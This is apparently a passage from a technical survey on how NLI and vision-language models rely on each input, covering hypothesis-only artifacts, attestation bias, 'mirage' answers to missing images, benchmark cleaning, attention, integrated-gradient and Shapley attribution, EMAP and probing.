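On the defeasible items, the model scored within a point of 76 percent when a weakener became a strengthener or the reverse. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the model as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy on edited examples". That is true for seven of the eight kinds of edit and for the SNLI average of 73 percent. The exception is edits from neutral to entailment, where the model got 21 of 50 items right. Random guessing among the three labels would get about 17.

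The details that workers added to neutral hypotheses may explain this exception. A new premise that turns one of these items into an entailment has to supply the added detail, and the model has to use that detail despite a cue that almost always went with "neutral" in training. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model kept its old answer on the other 29 items or switched to "contradiction".

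Even the average of 73 percent is well below the 91 percent that this model scored on ordinary SNLI items. The gap may come partly from reliance on the hypothesis, partly from items on which people disagree, and partly from unusual scenes, such as a girl crossing the Sahara on an ox, that few photo captions describe. Even so, the model's answers usually followed the premise. This is why *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, whose hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86 to 96 percent on data written by language models, leaves open how much such artifacts harm the models trained on them.

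### Hypotheses that a model already believes

A large language model can also answer from the hypothesis alone because the hypothesis appeared as a claim in its pretraining text, a cause unrelated to NLI datasets. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call this attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Each model received four worked examples and then judged pairs of sentences that differ only in their verb phrase, such as *George Bush was the Governor of Texas* and *George Bush is a politician from Texas*.

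The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that fitted the same kinds of names, producing premises like *George Bush resided in Texas*. Because the hypothesis should no longer follow, they counted every answer of "entailment" as an error. The models made this error 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as often when they had called the hypothesis true as when they hadn't. Inspection showed that 9.6 percent of the random premises happened to entail their hypothesis. These could inflate the ratios only if they occurred mainly with hypotheses the models had called true.

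Another test changed the names but kept the logic the same. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment holds for any other exporter and product. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3 percent of the entailments with their original names, 55.3 percent with random well-known names and 66.5 percent with rare names. Precision (the share of its "entailment" answers that were right) rose slightly. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the model uses names to retrieve memorized text. Instructing it to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

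The effect on scores could be large. The researchers split their main dataset by whether the correct label agreed with attestation, then measured how well each model separated entailments from the rest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where the two agreed and 10.8 where they conflicted. On RTE-1, an older and more varied dataset, the drops were smaller, and PaLM fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

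McKenna and colleagues describe the false entailments as occurring "regardless of the premise", which is a stronger claim than the ratios support. A doubled error rate means that prior belief has a strong influence, but the premise could have a strong influence too. They also found that, with the names masked, models are biased toward "entailment" when the premise's verb phrase is rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's. This bias depends on both sentences, so a model with this bias is using the premise, though not in the right way.

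*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias with the hypothesis-only baseline. Both lead to answers that don't depend on the premise, but attestation bias comes from pretraining, while the baseline relies on artifacts in a training set. Removing give-away words from a dataset therefore doesn't remove the bias when hypotheses are well-known facts.

More recent work suggests that models can recognize contrary evidence without acting on it. *DERELAB* (2026) gives language models new evidence against a conclusion and asks whether the conclusion still follows and what effect the evidence has. Several models labeled the evidence as weakening the conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. The two answers conflict only when the evidence is strong enough to overturn the conclusion. Nearly all the models tested showed this bias toward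 keeping the conclusion, but letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering suppressed it, so the older results may not apply to current reasoning models.

### Questions about images that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues made deleting the image from a VLM's input the best-known ablation of recent years with *Mirage* (2026). They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories that presuppose an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without one. A "mirage" is an answer that describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60 percent of the questions on average. When the models were also instructed to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 percent for most of them.

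The answers were detailed, and the models contradicted one another. GPT-5 described kidney when asked to identify the tissue on a slide, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times in each of five medical fields to diagnose a nonexistent scan or photo. Its diagnoses leaned heavily toward disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, which is a practical danger wherever an upload can fail. Models in ordinary chat interfaces produced fewer mirages, but the difference disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment.

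A mirage is poor evidence about how a model treats an image that it does receive. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages by what training leaves out. The training data always pair a question with its own image, so nothing in training determines what the model does when the image is missing. Training may also give the model little reason to rely on the image. For a question *Q*, image *V* and answer *A*, the best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model overall by exactly

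*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

This difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Ethayarajh and colleagues' figures give the same kind of difference for the premise, but this one assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The difference is small when the answers can mostly be predicted from the questions, and a model then loses little by ignoring the image.

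Ahmed and colleagues then compared deleting an image with swapping it for another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, answered as if the image supported the question for 74 percent of black images, 38 percent of wrong images of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and 24 percent of images of a different kind. The model's response therefore depended a good deal on what the image contained, and a test that used only black images would make the model look much worse.

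Their training experiments separate the two questions more clearly. After further training on ordinary questions with the right images, the model produced mirages for every black image. When they added black images to the training data, with refusal as the correct response, the mirage rate on black images dropped to zero. The rate on wrong images of the same kind only fell from 94 to 92 percent, and accuracy on real images was 59 percent, compared with 56 percent without the black images in training. The response to a black image therefore depended on whether training had included black images, and changing it barely affected the response to other images. Adding both kinds of wrong image to the training data as well lowered the overall mirage rate to 6 percent, but the model then also declined to answer 22 percent of the questions that had the right image.

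Ahmed and colleagues also criticize how *Mirage* counts mirages. Asadi and colleagues used a language model as a judge that sees only the response. On 420 responses labeled by people, a judge of this kind caught 96 percent of the mirages, but only 48 percent of the responses it flagged were mirages. Its errors include flagging accurate descriptions of a wrong image, which can't happen when there is no image. The judge in this check was also GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the GPT-5 used in *Mirage*. The original rates may be too high, but we can't determine by how much from this check. Others have since labeled mirages in ordinary use by comparing a model's answers with and without the image, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests whether hidden states predict those labels.

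### How much accuracy survives without the image

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. They divided accuracy without the image by accuracy with it and called the result the mirage score. On average the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy, and scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent.

This ratio is misleading for multiple-choice questions, because some of the accuracy in both conditions comes from guessing. If *a*₀ is accuracy without the image, *a*₁ accuracy with it and *c* the accuracy of random guessing, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

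(*a*₀ − *c*) / (*a*₁ − *c*)

Suppose a model scores 50 percent without the image and 70 percent with it. The raw ratio is 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71. With four options, chance accuracy *c* is 0.25 and the corrected ratio is 0.25 / 0.45, or 0.56. On VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, every question is yes/no. The raw ratio for the same two accuracies would still be 0.71, but the corrected ratio would be zero, because the model's accuracy without the image is no better than chance.

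Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to calculate both ratios for three of the models on three benchmarks. The corrected column below uses a chance rate of 20 percent for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), which have five answer options, and 25 percent for the four-option version of MMMU-Pro (academic subjects).

| Benchmark and model | Without image (%) | With image (%) | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
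|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
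| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A corrected ratio of about one half is still high for tests of vision. But the figures for Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest of the three models with images, are much lower than the headline range. They also conflict with a central claim of *Mirage*, that for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1 percent without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9 percent and gained 39.9 points. The scores without images come from the study's part on cleaning benchmarks, so they may be from separate runs. Refusals could also be lowering Gemini-3-Pro's ratio, since a model gets no credit for declining to answer without an image, even though that is the best possible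 response.

Neither ratio measures how much a model uses the images it receives, because a model may use an image it doesn't need, as Srikanth and Rudinger's model did with premises. Asadi and colleagues accept this and write that they don't claim models never use images.

When the image is removed, the wording of the prompt also affects the result. In "mirage mode" the researchers sent the usual prompt without the image. In "guess mode" they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried, and on MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that the model works differently in the two modes and that mirage mode draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. That explanation is speculative, because they didn't examine the model's internals and the guess prompt also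 asked for a written reason. The results give stronger support to a practical conclusion, which is that people who build benchmarks will probably miss some questions that don't need the image if they filter with a guess prompt, as they often do.

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier VLMs in their comparison. It also beat radiologists, who hadn't studied the training questions, by more than 10 percent on average. This partial-input baseline is evidence that ReXVQA's questions contain cues to the answers, but it doesn't show whether the frontier models used those cues. Their lower scores suggest that they didn't use them fully.

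### Removing the questions that don't need the image

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean. The method first tests every model in a comparison on the benchmark without images. It then deletes each question that any of the models answered correctly and tests the models with images on the remaining questions. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, B-Clean removed 77 percent of the questions in MicroVQA, 74 percent in MedXpertQA-MM and 75 percent in MMMU-Pro.

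Many of those deletions would happen even on a flawless benchmark. If three models guessed at random and independently, the probability that at least one would answer a four-option question correctly is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. With five options, it is 49 percent. The models removed a larger share of questions than that, so they did use some information in the text, but lucky guesses may account for a large part of the deletions. The number of questions removed by lucky guesses also grows with each model added to the comparison.

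The remaining questions are a biased sample, because they are the ones that all three models guessed wrong from the text. They include questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, and any that are unusually hard or have a mistake in the answer key. On MicroVQA, accuracy with images fell from 61–69 percent to 15–23 percent, which is about chance. The selection alone lowers the scores, so this drop doesn't show that the models can't read microscope images. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating B-Clean scores as absolute and recommend using them only to rank the models that took part.

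After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places in the rankings on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but they were only 1.1 and 2.0 points apart, respectively, or about five and ten questions. Differences of that size could easily be noise.

The cleaned benchmarks are more useful as evidence that models do use images. A model that ignored the image and always gave the same answer to the same text would score zero on them, because B-Clean removes every question the model answers correctly without the image. On the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the three models scored between 67 and 73 percent with the images. The same models had got all of these questions wrong without the images, so random variation between runs can't plausibly explain their scores.

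### Four input settings in a Polish medical exam

In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) removed the question as well as the image. Their benchmark has 286 questions with images from the specialist exams for Polish doctors and dentists. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20 percent. The researchers gave nine VLMs the options alone, with the question, with the image, or with both. Following *Mirage*, they didn't tell the models when an image was missing.

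The models beat chance when given only the answer options. On a control set of questions that never had images, GPT-5.6-sol picked the right option 42.9 percent of the time without seeing the question, and the models did about as well on the questions with images when given only the options. One published item suggests how they could do this. It shows a head scan and asks which of five statements about the injury is false. Four fit one kind of bleeding, between the skull and the membrane beneath it, and the fifth gives a different cause, so someone who knows the medicine can pick it out without the scan.

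Nearly all the models did better with the question and no image than with the image and no question. Pokrywka and colleagues take this as a sign that models get more from text than from images. But removing the question also removes the task, and a doctor given the scan and the five statements would also have trouble without knowing whether to look for a true or a false one.

A better comparison keeps the question and groups the items by how much they need the image. The researchers judged that 140 questions depend mainly on the image, 131 need both image and text, and 15 can be answered from the text alone. The table combines the last two groups and gives accuracy in percent.

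| Model | Mainly image, image removed | Mainly image, full input | Other questions, image removed | Other questions, full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, without reasoning | 42.9 | 72.1 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, with reasoning | 54.3 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.0 | 52.1 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36.4 | 47.1 | 68.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 29.3 | 28.6 | 44.5 | 48.0 |

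On the questions that depend mainly on the image, seeing it raised GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy by 29 points without reasoning and 19 with reasoning, so the model clearly used the images. LLaVA-Bielik-11B, a small model adapted to Polish, gained nothing. Overall accuracy would have hidden this difference, because the image hardly helps any model on half of the benchmark's questions. GPT-5.6-sol got more than 80 percent of those right without the image, although the researchers had judged that nearly all of them needed it. They based their labels on what a careful doctor would need, but a model that knows which diagnoses usually go with which symptoms can often answer without the image.

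Every model was less accurate on the questions that depend mainly on the image, even with the full input. Pokrywka and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on text. These questions may also be harder, since they require reading a scan or a heart trace with little clinical history. Human candidates scored about 70 percent on both the questions with images and the text-only control set, but the score for questions with images combines those that depend mainly on the image with those that don't, so we can't tell from it whether the former are harder.

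## Dividing credit for an answer between the inputs

Attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to an answer. The parts can be words, regions of an image or whole inputs. The score can be an attention weight, which the model already computes; an integrated gradient, which comes from the model's derivatives; or a Shapley value, which comes from running the model repeatedly with different parts masked.

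### Attention weights

An attention layer takes a weighted average of several vectors, with weights that sum to one. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether these weights explain a model's answers. Their NLI model runs an LSTM over the premise to get a state *h*ₜ for each word, scores each state against a vector for the hypothesis, and turns the scores into weights *α*ₜ. A classifier then receives the average Σ *α*ₜ*h*ₜ. If the weights explain the answer, and *runs* had most of the weight in the dog example, then the model answered "contradiction" mainly because the dog was running.

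If attention explains a model's answer, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention, by gradient and by how much deleting the word changed the output. On SNLI, Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.36 to 0.42 between attention and gradients, depending on the label, and about 0.44 between attention and deletion. Gradients and deletion agreed better with each other than deletion did with attention on the other datasets, but not on SNLI, so the modest correlations there may be due to the limits of gradients and deletion as much as those of attention.

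They also shuffled each item's weights among the words 100 times, keeping the states fixed, and recorded the median change in the predicted probabilities. They report that shuffling often changed the output very little across their datasets, which include SNLI. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. In one SNLI item, the premise is about a man standing outside an ice cream shop, holding up his bike, and the hypothesis is that a man is running on foot. The new weights changed the output for this item by only 0.002, so two very different heat maps could be presented as explanations of the same answer.

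Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights item by item, without showing that any trained model would compute them. They trained whole models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the weights were harder to change than the item-by-item search had suggested. They also passed the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On movie reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.700 with weights from an imitating model. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide *an* explanation, though not the only one. They tested only binary classification of single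 texts and left NLI to later work.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, shuffled the attention weights on SNLI, and accuracy fell from 75.7 to 34.7 percent, compared with an average loss of about 4 points on single-text tasks. They argue from this that attention is interpretable when a task has two inputs.

The design of their model suggests a simpler reason for the drop. The classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise states, so the hypothesis can affect the answer only through the weights, and shuffling them probably destroyed most of the information from the hypothesis. When Vashishth and colleagues trained and tested the model with equal weights, it scored 33.9 percent, as expected from a model that receives only the premise. The model clearly needs its weights, but the word with the highest weight isn't necessarily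 the reason for the answer. The weights also can't divide credit between the premise and the hypothesis, because they cover only premise words.

Jain and Wallace suspect the problem arises because an LSTM's state at one word also contains information about the other words. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on SNLI rose to between 0.53 and 0.59. The same caution applies to BERT, whose states mix information from both sentences.

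Attention could still be useful if it picked out the words that people consider important. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared attention weights with human annotations of SNLI items and found only a loose relation. This comparison tests plausibility, or whether an explanation looks right to a person, and a plausible explanation may still misdescribe what the model computed.

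### Integrated gradients and the words of a question

A gradient measures how much the output changes when one feature of the input changes slightly. If the model is already certain of its answer, the gradient can be close to zero even for a word that mattered. Integrated gradients address this by adding up the gradients on the way from an uninformative baseline *x*′ to the real input *x*. For feature *i*,

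IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

where *F* is the probability of the answer and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). Suppose the probability of "red" is 0.2 for the traffic light with an empty question and 0.9 with "What color is the light?" The words of the question then divide 0.7 between them.

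The method can reveal odd associations between words and predictions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" sensibly counted toward a numeric answer, but the name "charles" counted toward a yes/no answer.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, applied integrated gradients to a VQA model that scored 61.1 percent on the original VQA dataset. Their baseline was the same image with an empty question. The words that most often had the highest attribution were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", while informative nouns often had very little. For example, the model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, but gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were.

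When the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. It kept 44 percent with no words, so "color" added little. The researchers take the result for empty questions as evidence that the model relies largely on the image. But the original accuracy was 61.1 percent, so the model answered only 27 percent of the empty questions correctly, and it may have gotten some of those right by giving common answers such as "yes" regardless of the image. The researchers also suspect that the model uses the generic words to identify what type of answer to give, then chooses among a few answers that suit the picture.

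Mudrakarta and colleagues used the attributions to design attacks on the model. They wrote prefixes with high-attribution words, keeping the meaning of the question unchanged, and compared them with prefixes made of other words.

| Prefix added to every question | Built from high-attribution words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1 |
| "in not a lot of words" | Yes | 35.5 |
| "in not many words" | Yes | 32.5 |
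| "what is the answer to" | Yes | 31.7 |
| "tell me" | No | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | No | 55.7 |
| "answer this for me" | No | 49.8 |

Any unfamiliar prefix may lower accuracy somewhat, but length doesn't explain the difference. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and the first lowered accuracy by 17 points more. If an answer counts only when it is right under all three prefixes of a kind, accuracy is 19 percent for the prefixes built from the attributions and 46.9 percent for the others.

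In another test, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with a noun that usually had low attribution, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The model kept the same answer for 75.6 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. In both tests, the evidence about what the model uses comes from the edits, and the researchers used the attributions mainly to choose those edits.

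Because the baseline kept the image, these attributions divide credit only among the words of the question. Giving the image a share would require a baseline for it too. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes an ongoing debate over the choice of baseline, with black images and padding tokens as common options. A black image is a strange input, and changing the baseline can change the attributions.

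### Shapley values for two inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player gets the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. With a premise *P* and a hypothesis *H*, there are only two orders. If *v* is the accuracy with the inputs in brackets, then

*φ_P* = ½[*v*(*P*) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(*P*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)]

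*φ_H* = ½[*v*(*H*) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(*P*, *H*) − *v*(*P*)]

On SNLI, Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa models scored 0.91 with both sentences and 0.70 with the hypothesis alone. Take 0.33 as the accuracy with neither sentence, and assume that the premise alone also gives 0.33. Then

*φ_P* = ½(0.33 − 0.33) + ½(0.91 − 0.70) = 0.105

*φ_H* = ½(0.70 − 0.33) + ½(0.91 − 0.33) = 0.475

The values for the premise and the hypothesis add up to 0.58, the total gain over chance, and the premise gets 18 percent of it. Adding the premise to the hypothesis raises accuracy by 0.21, but this increase requires both sentences, so the formula gives half of it to each. The calculation is only an illustration, because the accuracies come from separately trained models.

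To measure how much one model relies on each input, researchers apply the formula to that model alone and mask its inputs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for individual answers from a VLM. Its payoff is the fall in the answer's log-probability when padding vectors replace the image, the text or both. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses accuracy as the payoff and corrupts video, audio and text. In the three models for which it reports percentages, text received 44 to 64 percent of the credit, video 31 to 37 percent and audio at most 18 percent. It gives no percentages for models in which an input has a negative value, meaning that adding that input lowered accuracy on average.

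### Text and image shares

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, treat each text token and each image patch as a separate player. Their payoff is the model's output, such as the probability that a caption matches an image, whether or not the output is correct. They mask text with a special token and image patches with zeros. A model with *p* tokens has 2*ᵖ* possible subsets, so they sample 2*p* + 1 of them. The text share is

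T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

where Φ_T is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of the text tokens and Φ_I is the same sum for the image patches. Suppose two words contribute +0.30 and −0.20 and one patch contributes +0.10. The text and the image each raise the output by 0.10 overall, but the text share is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83 percent. MM-SHAP therefore measures how active an input is, including effects that cancel out.

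The main argument against using accuracy to divide credit between the inputs comes from mismatched pairs. A model that compares a dog photo with a caption about a cat should answer "no match". It will probably give the same answer if the photo is removed, so its accuracy doesn't fall, even though it used the photo the first time.

The table gives text shares in percent for three models from 2019 to 2021 that take both an image and text as input. The VALSE benchmark tests whether models notice small changes to captions. The figures here are for its correct captions.

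| Model | VQA | Matching captions | VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 51.5 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| CLIP | – | 50.3 | 50.7 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned for VQA | 66.7 | 64.1 | 62.4 |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that models differ in which input they favor. They found that LXMERT leans toward the image on VALSE. They cite this in support of Stella Frank and colleagues, who found through ablations that the image mattered more, and against the Perceptual Score, an accuracy-based measure that gave the opposite result. But the Perceptual Score they quote for LXMERT is for VQA, where the model is balanced by their own measure. LXMERT's text share on captions also rose from 35.5 to 62.8 percent when random captions replaced the matching ones. A preference for one input seems to depend on the task and the items as well as the model.

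Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the measure to VLMs that generate answers one token at a time. They computed Shapley values for every output token, rescaled them so their absolute values summed to one, and averaged them over the answer. On VQA, four open models with 7 billion parameters had text shares of 85 to 97 percent. When the models explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, so the image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer.

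Part of the text share may come from the instructions in the prompt, so these figures are weaker evidence that VLMs neglect images than they look. Masking an instruction can change the output a great deal without removing anything about the question. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which adapts the method to speech recognition from sound and video, leaves prompt tokens out of its analysis for all models. The text shares were also 90 percent or more for three of the VLMs on a version of the GQA dataset balanced to make language alone less useful. If the high shares came mainly from shortcuts in the questions, they should be lower there. The four models date from October 2023 to August 2024, so the figures may not describe current VLMs. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which applies Shapley values to questions about videos, says that earlier work usually found a preference for language.

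### Whether a model combines its inputs or adds them

Two very different models can produce equal shares. If accuracy is 0.5 with no input, 0.5 with either input alone and 1 with both, as in XOR, each input gets 0.25. If either input alone raises accuracy to 0.75 and both together still give 1, each input again gets 0.25, although none of the gain now depends on combining them. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) proposes a measure that takes such interactions into account. But the result is still a text share and an image share that add up to 100 percent, and readers can't tell from these two numbers alone how large the interaction was.

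Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, isolate the interaction with a method called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection). They run a trained model *f* on every pairing of *N* texts with *N* images, including pairs that don't belong together. For text *tᵢ* and image *vᵢ*, they replace the model's scores with

*f̂*(*tᵢ*, *vᵢ*) = (1/*N*) Σ*ⱼ* *f*(*tᵢ*, *vⱼ*) + (1/*N*) Σ*ⱼ* *f*(*tⱼ*, *vᵢ*) − *μ*

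where *μ* is the average over all the pairs. The two sums measure what the text contributes averaged over all images and what the image contributes averaged over all texts. The result is the closest approximation to the model, in squared error, that merely adds a score for the text to a score for the image. If accuracy falls, the model was combining its inputs in a way that helped.

Hessel and Lee suggest also applying EMAP to premises and hypotheses. Suppose the premises are "The dog is running" and "The dog is napping", and the hypotheses are "The dog is moving" and "The dog is sleeping". If a model scores "entailment" as 1 when the sentences agree and 0 when they conflict, each premise averages 0.5 over the hypotheses, each hypothesis averages 0.5 over the premises, and *μ* is 0.5. EMAP gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for all four pairs, so its scores no longer distinguish entailment from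 contradiction.

On VQA v2, EMAP reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for always giving the most common answer. On GQA, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 41.0 percent. LXMERT was therefore combining the question and the image on many items, which its balanced text share on VQA could not have shown.

The results were different on seven tasks built from social media posts, which nobody had balanced to require both inputs. On six of them, EMAP made almost no difference. In one of these six, where the task is to judge the sentiment of tweets with images, the best model scored 80.9 percent and a linear model that only adds its inputs scored 76.1. The best model apparently did better because it had learned better separate scores for the text and the image, since it still scored 80.7 percent after EMAP had removed the interactions between them.

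The score can stay unchanged even when the model uses both inputs and the task requires both. For example, if the answer is "yes" only when both the text and the image have some feature, a model can add one point for each feature and answer "yes" when the total is two. With one yes/no feature per input, adding scores in this way can express 14 of the 16 possible rules, all except XOR and its opposite. With three features per input, Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random rules and found none that an additive model fitted perfectly.

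### Credit and correct use

If a VLM mistakes a red traffic light for a green one, the image may get most of the credit for the answer "green". MM-SHAP's shares are designed not to depend on whether the answer is right. Parcalabescu and Frank nevertheless suggest that it can test whether a model gives the right answer for the right reasons. The individual token scores can help with that, because they show details that the text share alone hides. In one of their examples, LXMERT correctly matched a caption to a photo, but the token scores showed that it had not connected the word "phone" with the phone in the picture.

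A share also doesn't show how much the inputs mattered in total. After fine-tuning for VQA, ALBEF labeled almost every image-caption pair as a match, including the mismatched ones. It still had a text share of 64 percent on the matching captions, because the calculation divides whatever effect there is, however small.

EMAP is more closely tied to correct answers, but it doesn't show what reasoning produced them either. In Feng and colleagues' artificial dataset, each sentence contains a code word, and the two words together determine the label. A model that had learned the code would fall to chance accuracy under EMAP, so it would look like a model that compares the sentences' meanings.

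## Probing the sentence representations of NLI models

Probing examines a model's hidden states, whereas ablation and attribution relate its inputs to its answers. Training a probe is simple, but high accuracy can have several causes, and much of the work since 2018 has tried to distinguish them.

### Training a probe

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) set out ten probing tasks that later studies reused. In one, a probe predicts from a sentence's vector whether the main verb is in the present or past tense.

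1. Collect labeled sentences. The researchers took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and labeled their tense with an automatic parser. They used 100,000 for training, 10,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of each tense.
2. Freeze the encoder, run it over every sentence and store the vectors.
3. Train a small neural network, the probe, to predict the tense from the vectors. Training changes the probe's weights but not the encoder's.
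4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test vectors.

The third step is to find the probe *g* that minimizes −Σ log *g*(*yᵢ* | *f*(*xᵢ*)), where *f* is the frozen encoder and *yᵢ* is the tense of sentence *xᵢ*.

The researchers also made sure that no main verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences. Otherwise the probe could classify a test sentence as past tense just by detecting a word it saw in training, such as "ran". Because the verb forms in the test are new, the probe has to find something that past-tense sentences have in common.

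One encoder was a bidirectional LSTM with the same design as InferSent's. After the encoder was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, a probe could predict tense from its vectors with 86.7 percent accuracy. A much higher score would mean little, because the parser had labeled only 85 percent of a checked sample of 200 test sentences correctly. The probe's accuracy does not by itself show that the encoder learned about tense because NLI requires it.

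### Untrained encoders

Conneau and colleagues also probed the same LSTM with random weights. The table gives probe accuracy in percent on four of the ten tasks. In the third task, the probe must predict which of 1,000 words the sentence contains, and in the fourth, whether one of its words has been replaced.

| Sentence vector | Tense | Number of the subject | Word in the sentence | Replaced word |
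|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 91.6 | 54.2 |
| LSTM, untrained | 89.2 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 73.3 |
| LSTM, trained on NLI | 86.7 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 62.1 |
| LSTM, trained to translate into German | 90.5 | 90.9 | 56.0 | 73.4 |

The untrained LSTM beat the NLI-trained one on all ten tasks, so the 86.7 percent is not evidence that NLI training taught the encoder anything about tense. The information came from the word vectors, which another model had already learned from a large amount of text. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore do well by detecting which tense is most common, without finding the main verb.

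Researchers test an untrained encoder so that they don't credit training with information that comes from the word vectors or the network's design. The design can supply a lot of it. The average of the word vectors was nearly useless for detecting a replaced word, but the untrained LSTM scored 73.3 percent. The effect of training also depends on the design. When Conneau and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a convolutional network, the NLI-trained version beat the untrained one on nine of the ten tasks.

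Random encoders can do well on NLI labels too. In 2019, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a random encoder's hypothesis vectors reached 63 percent accuracy.

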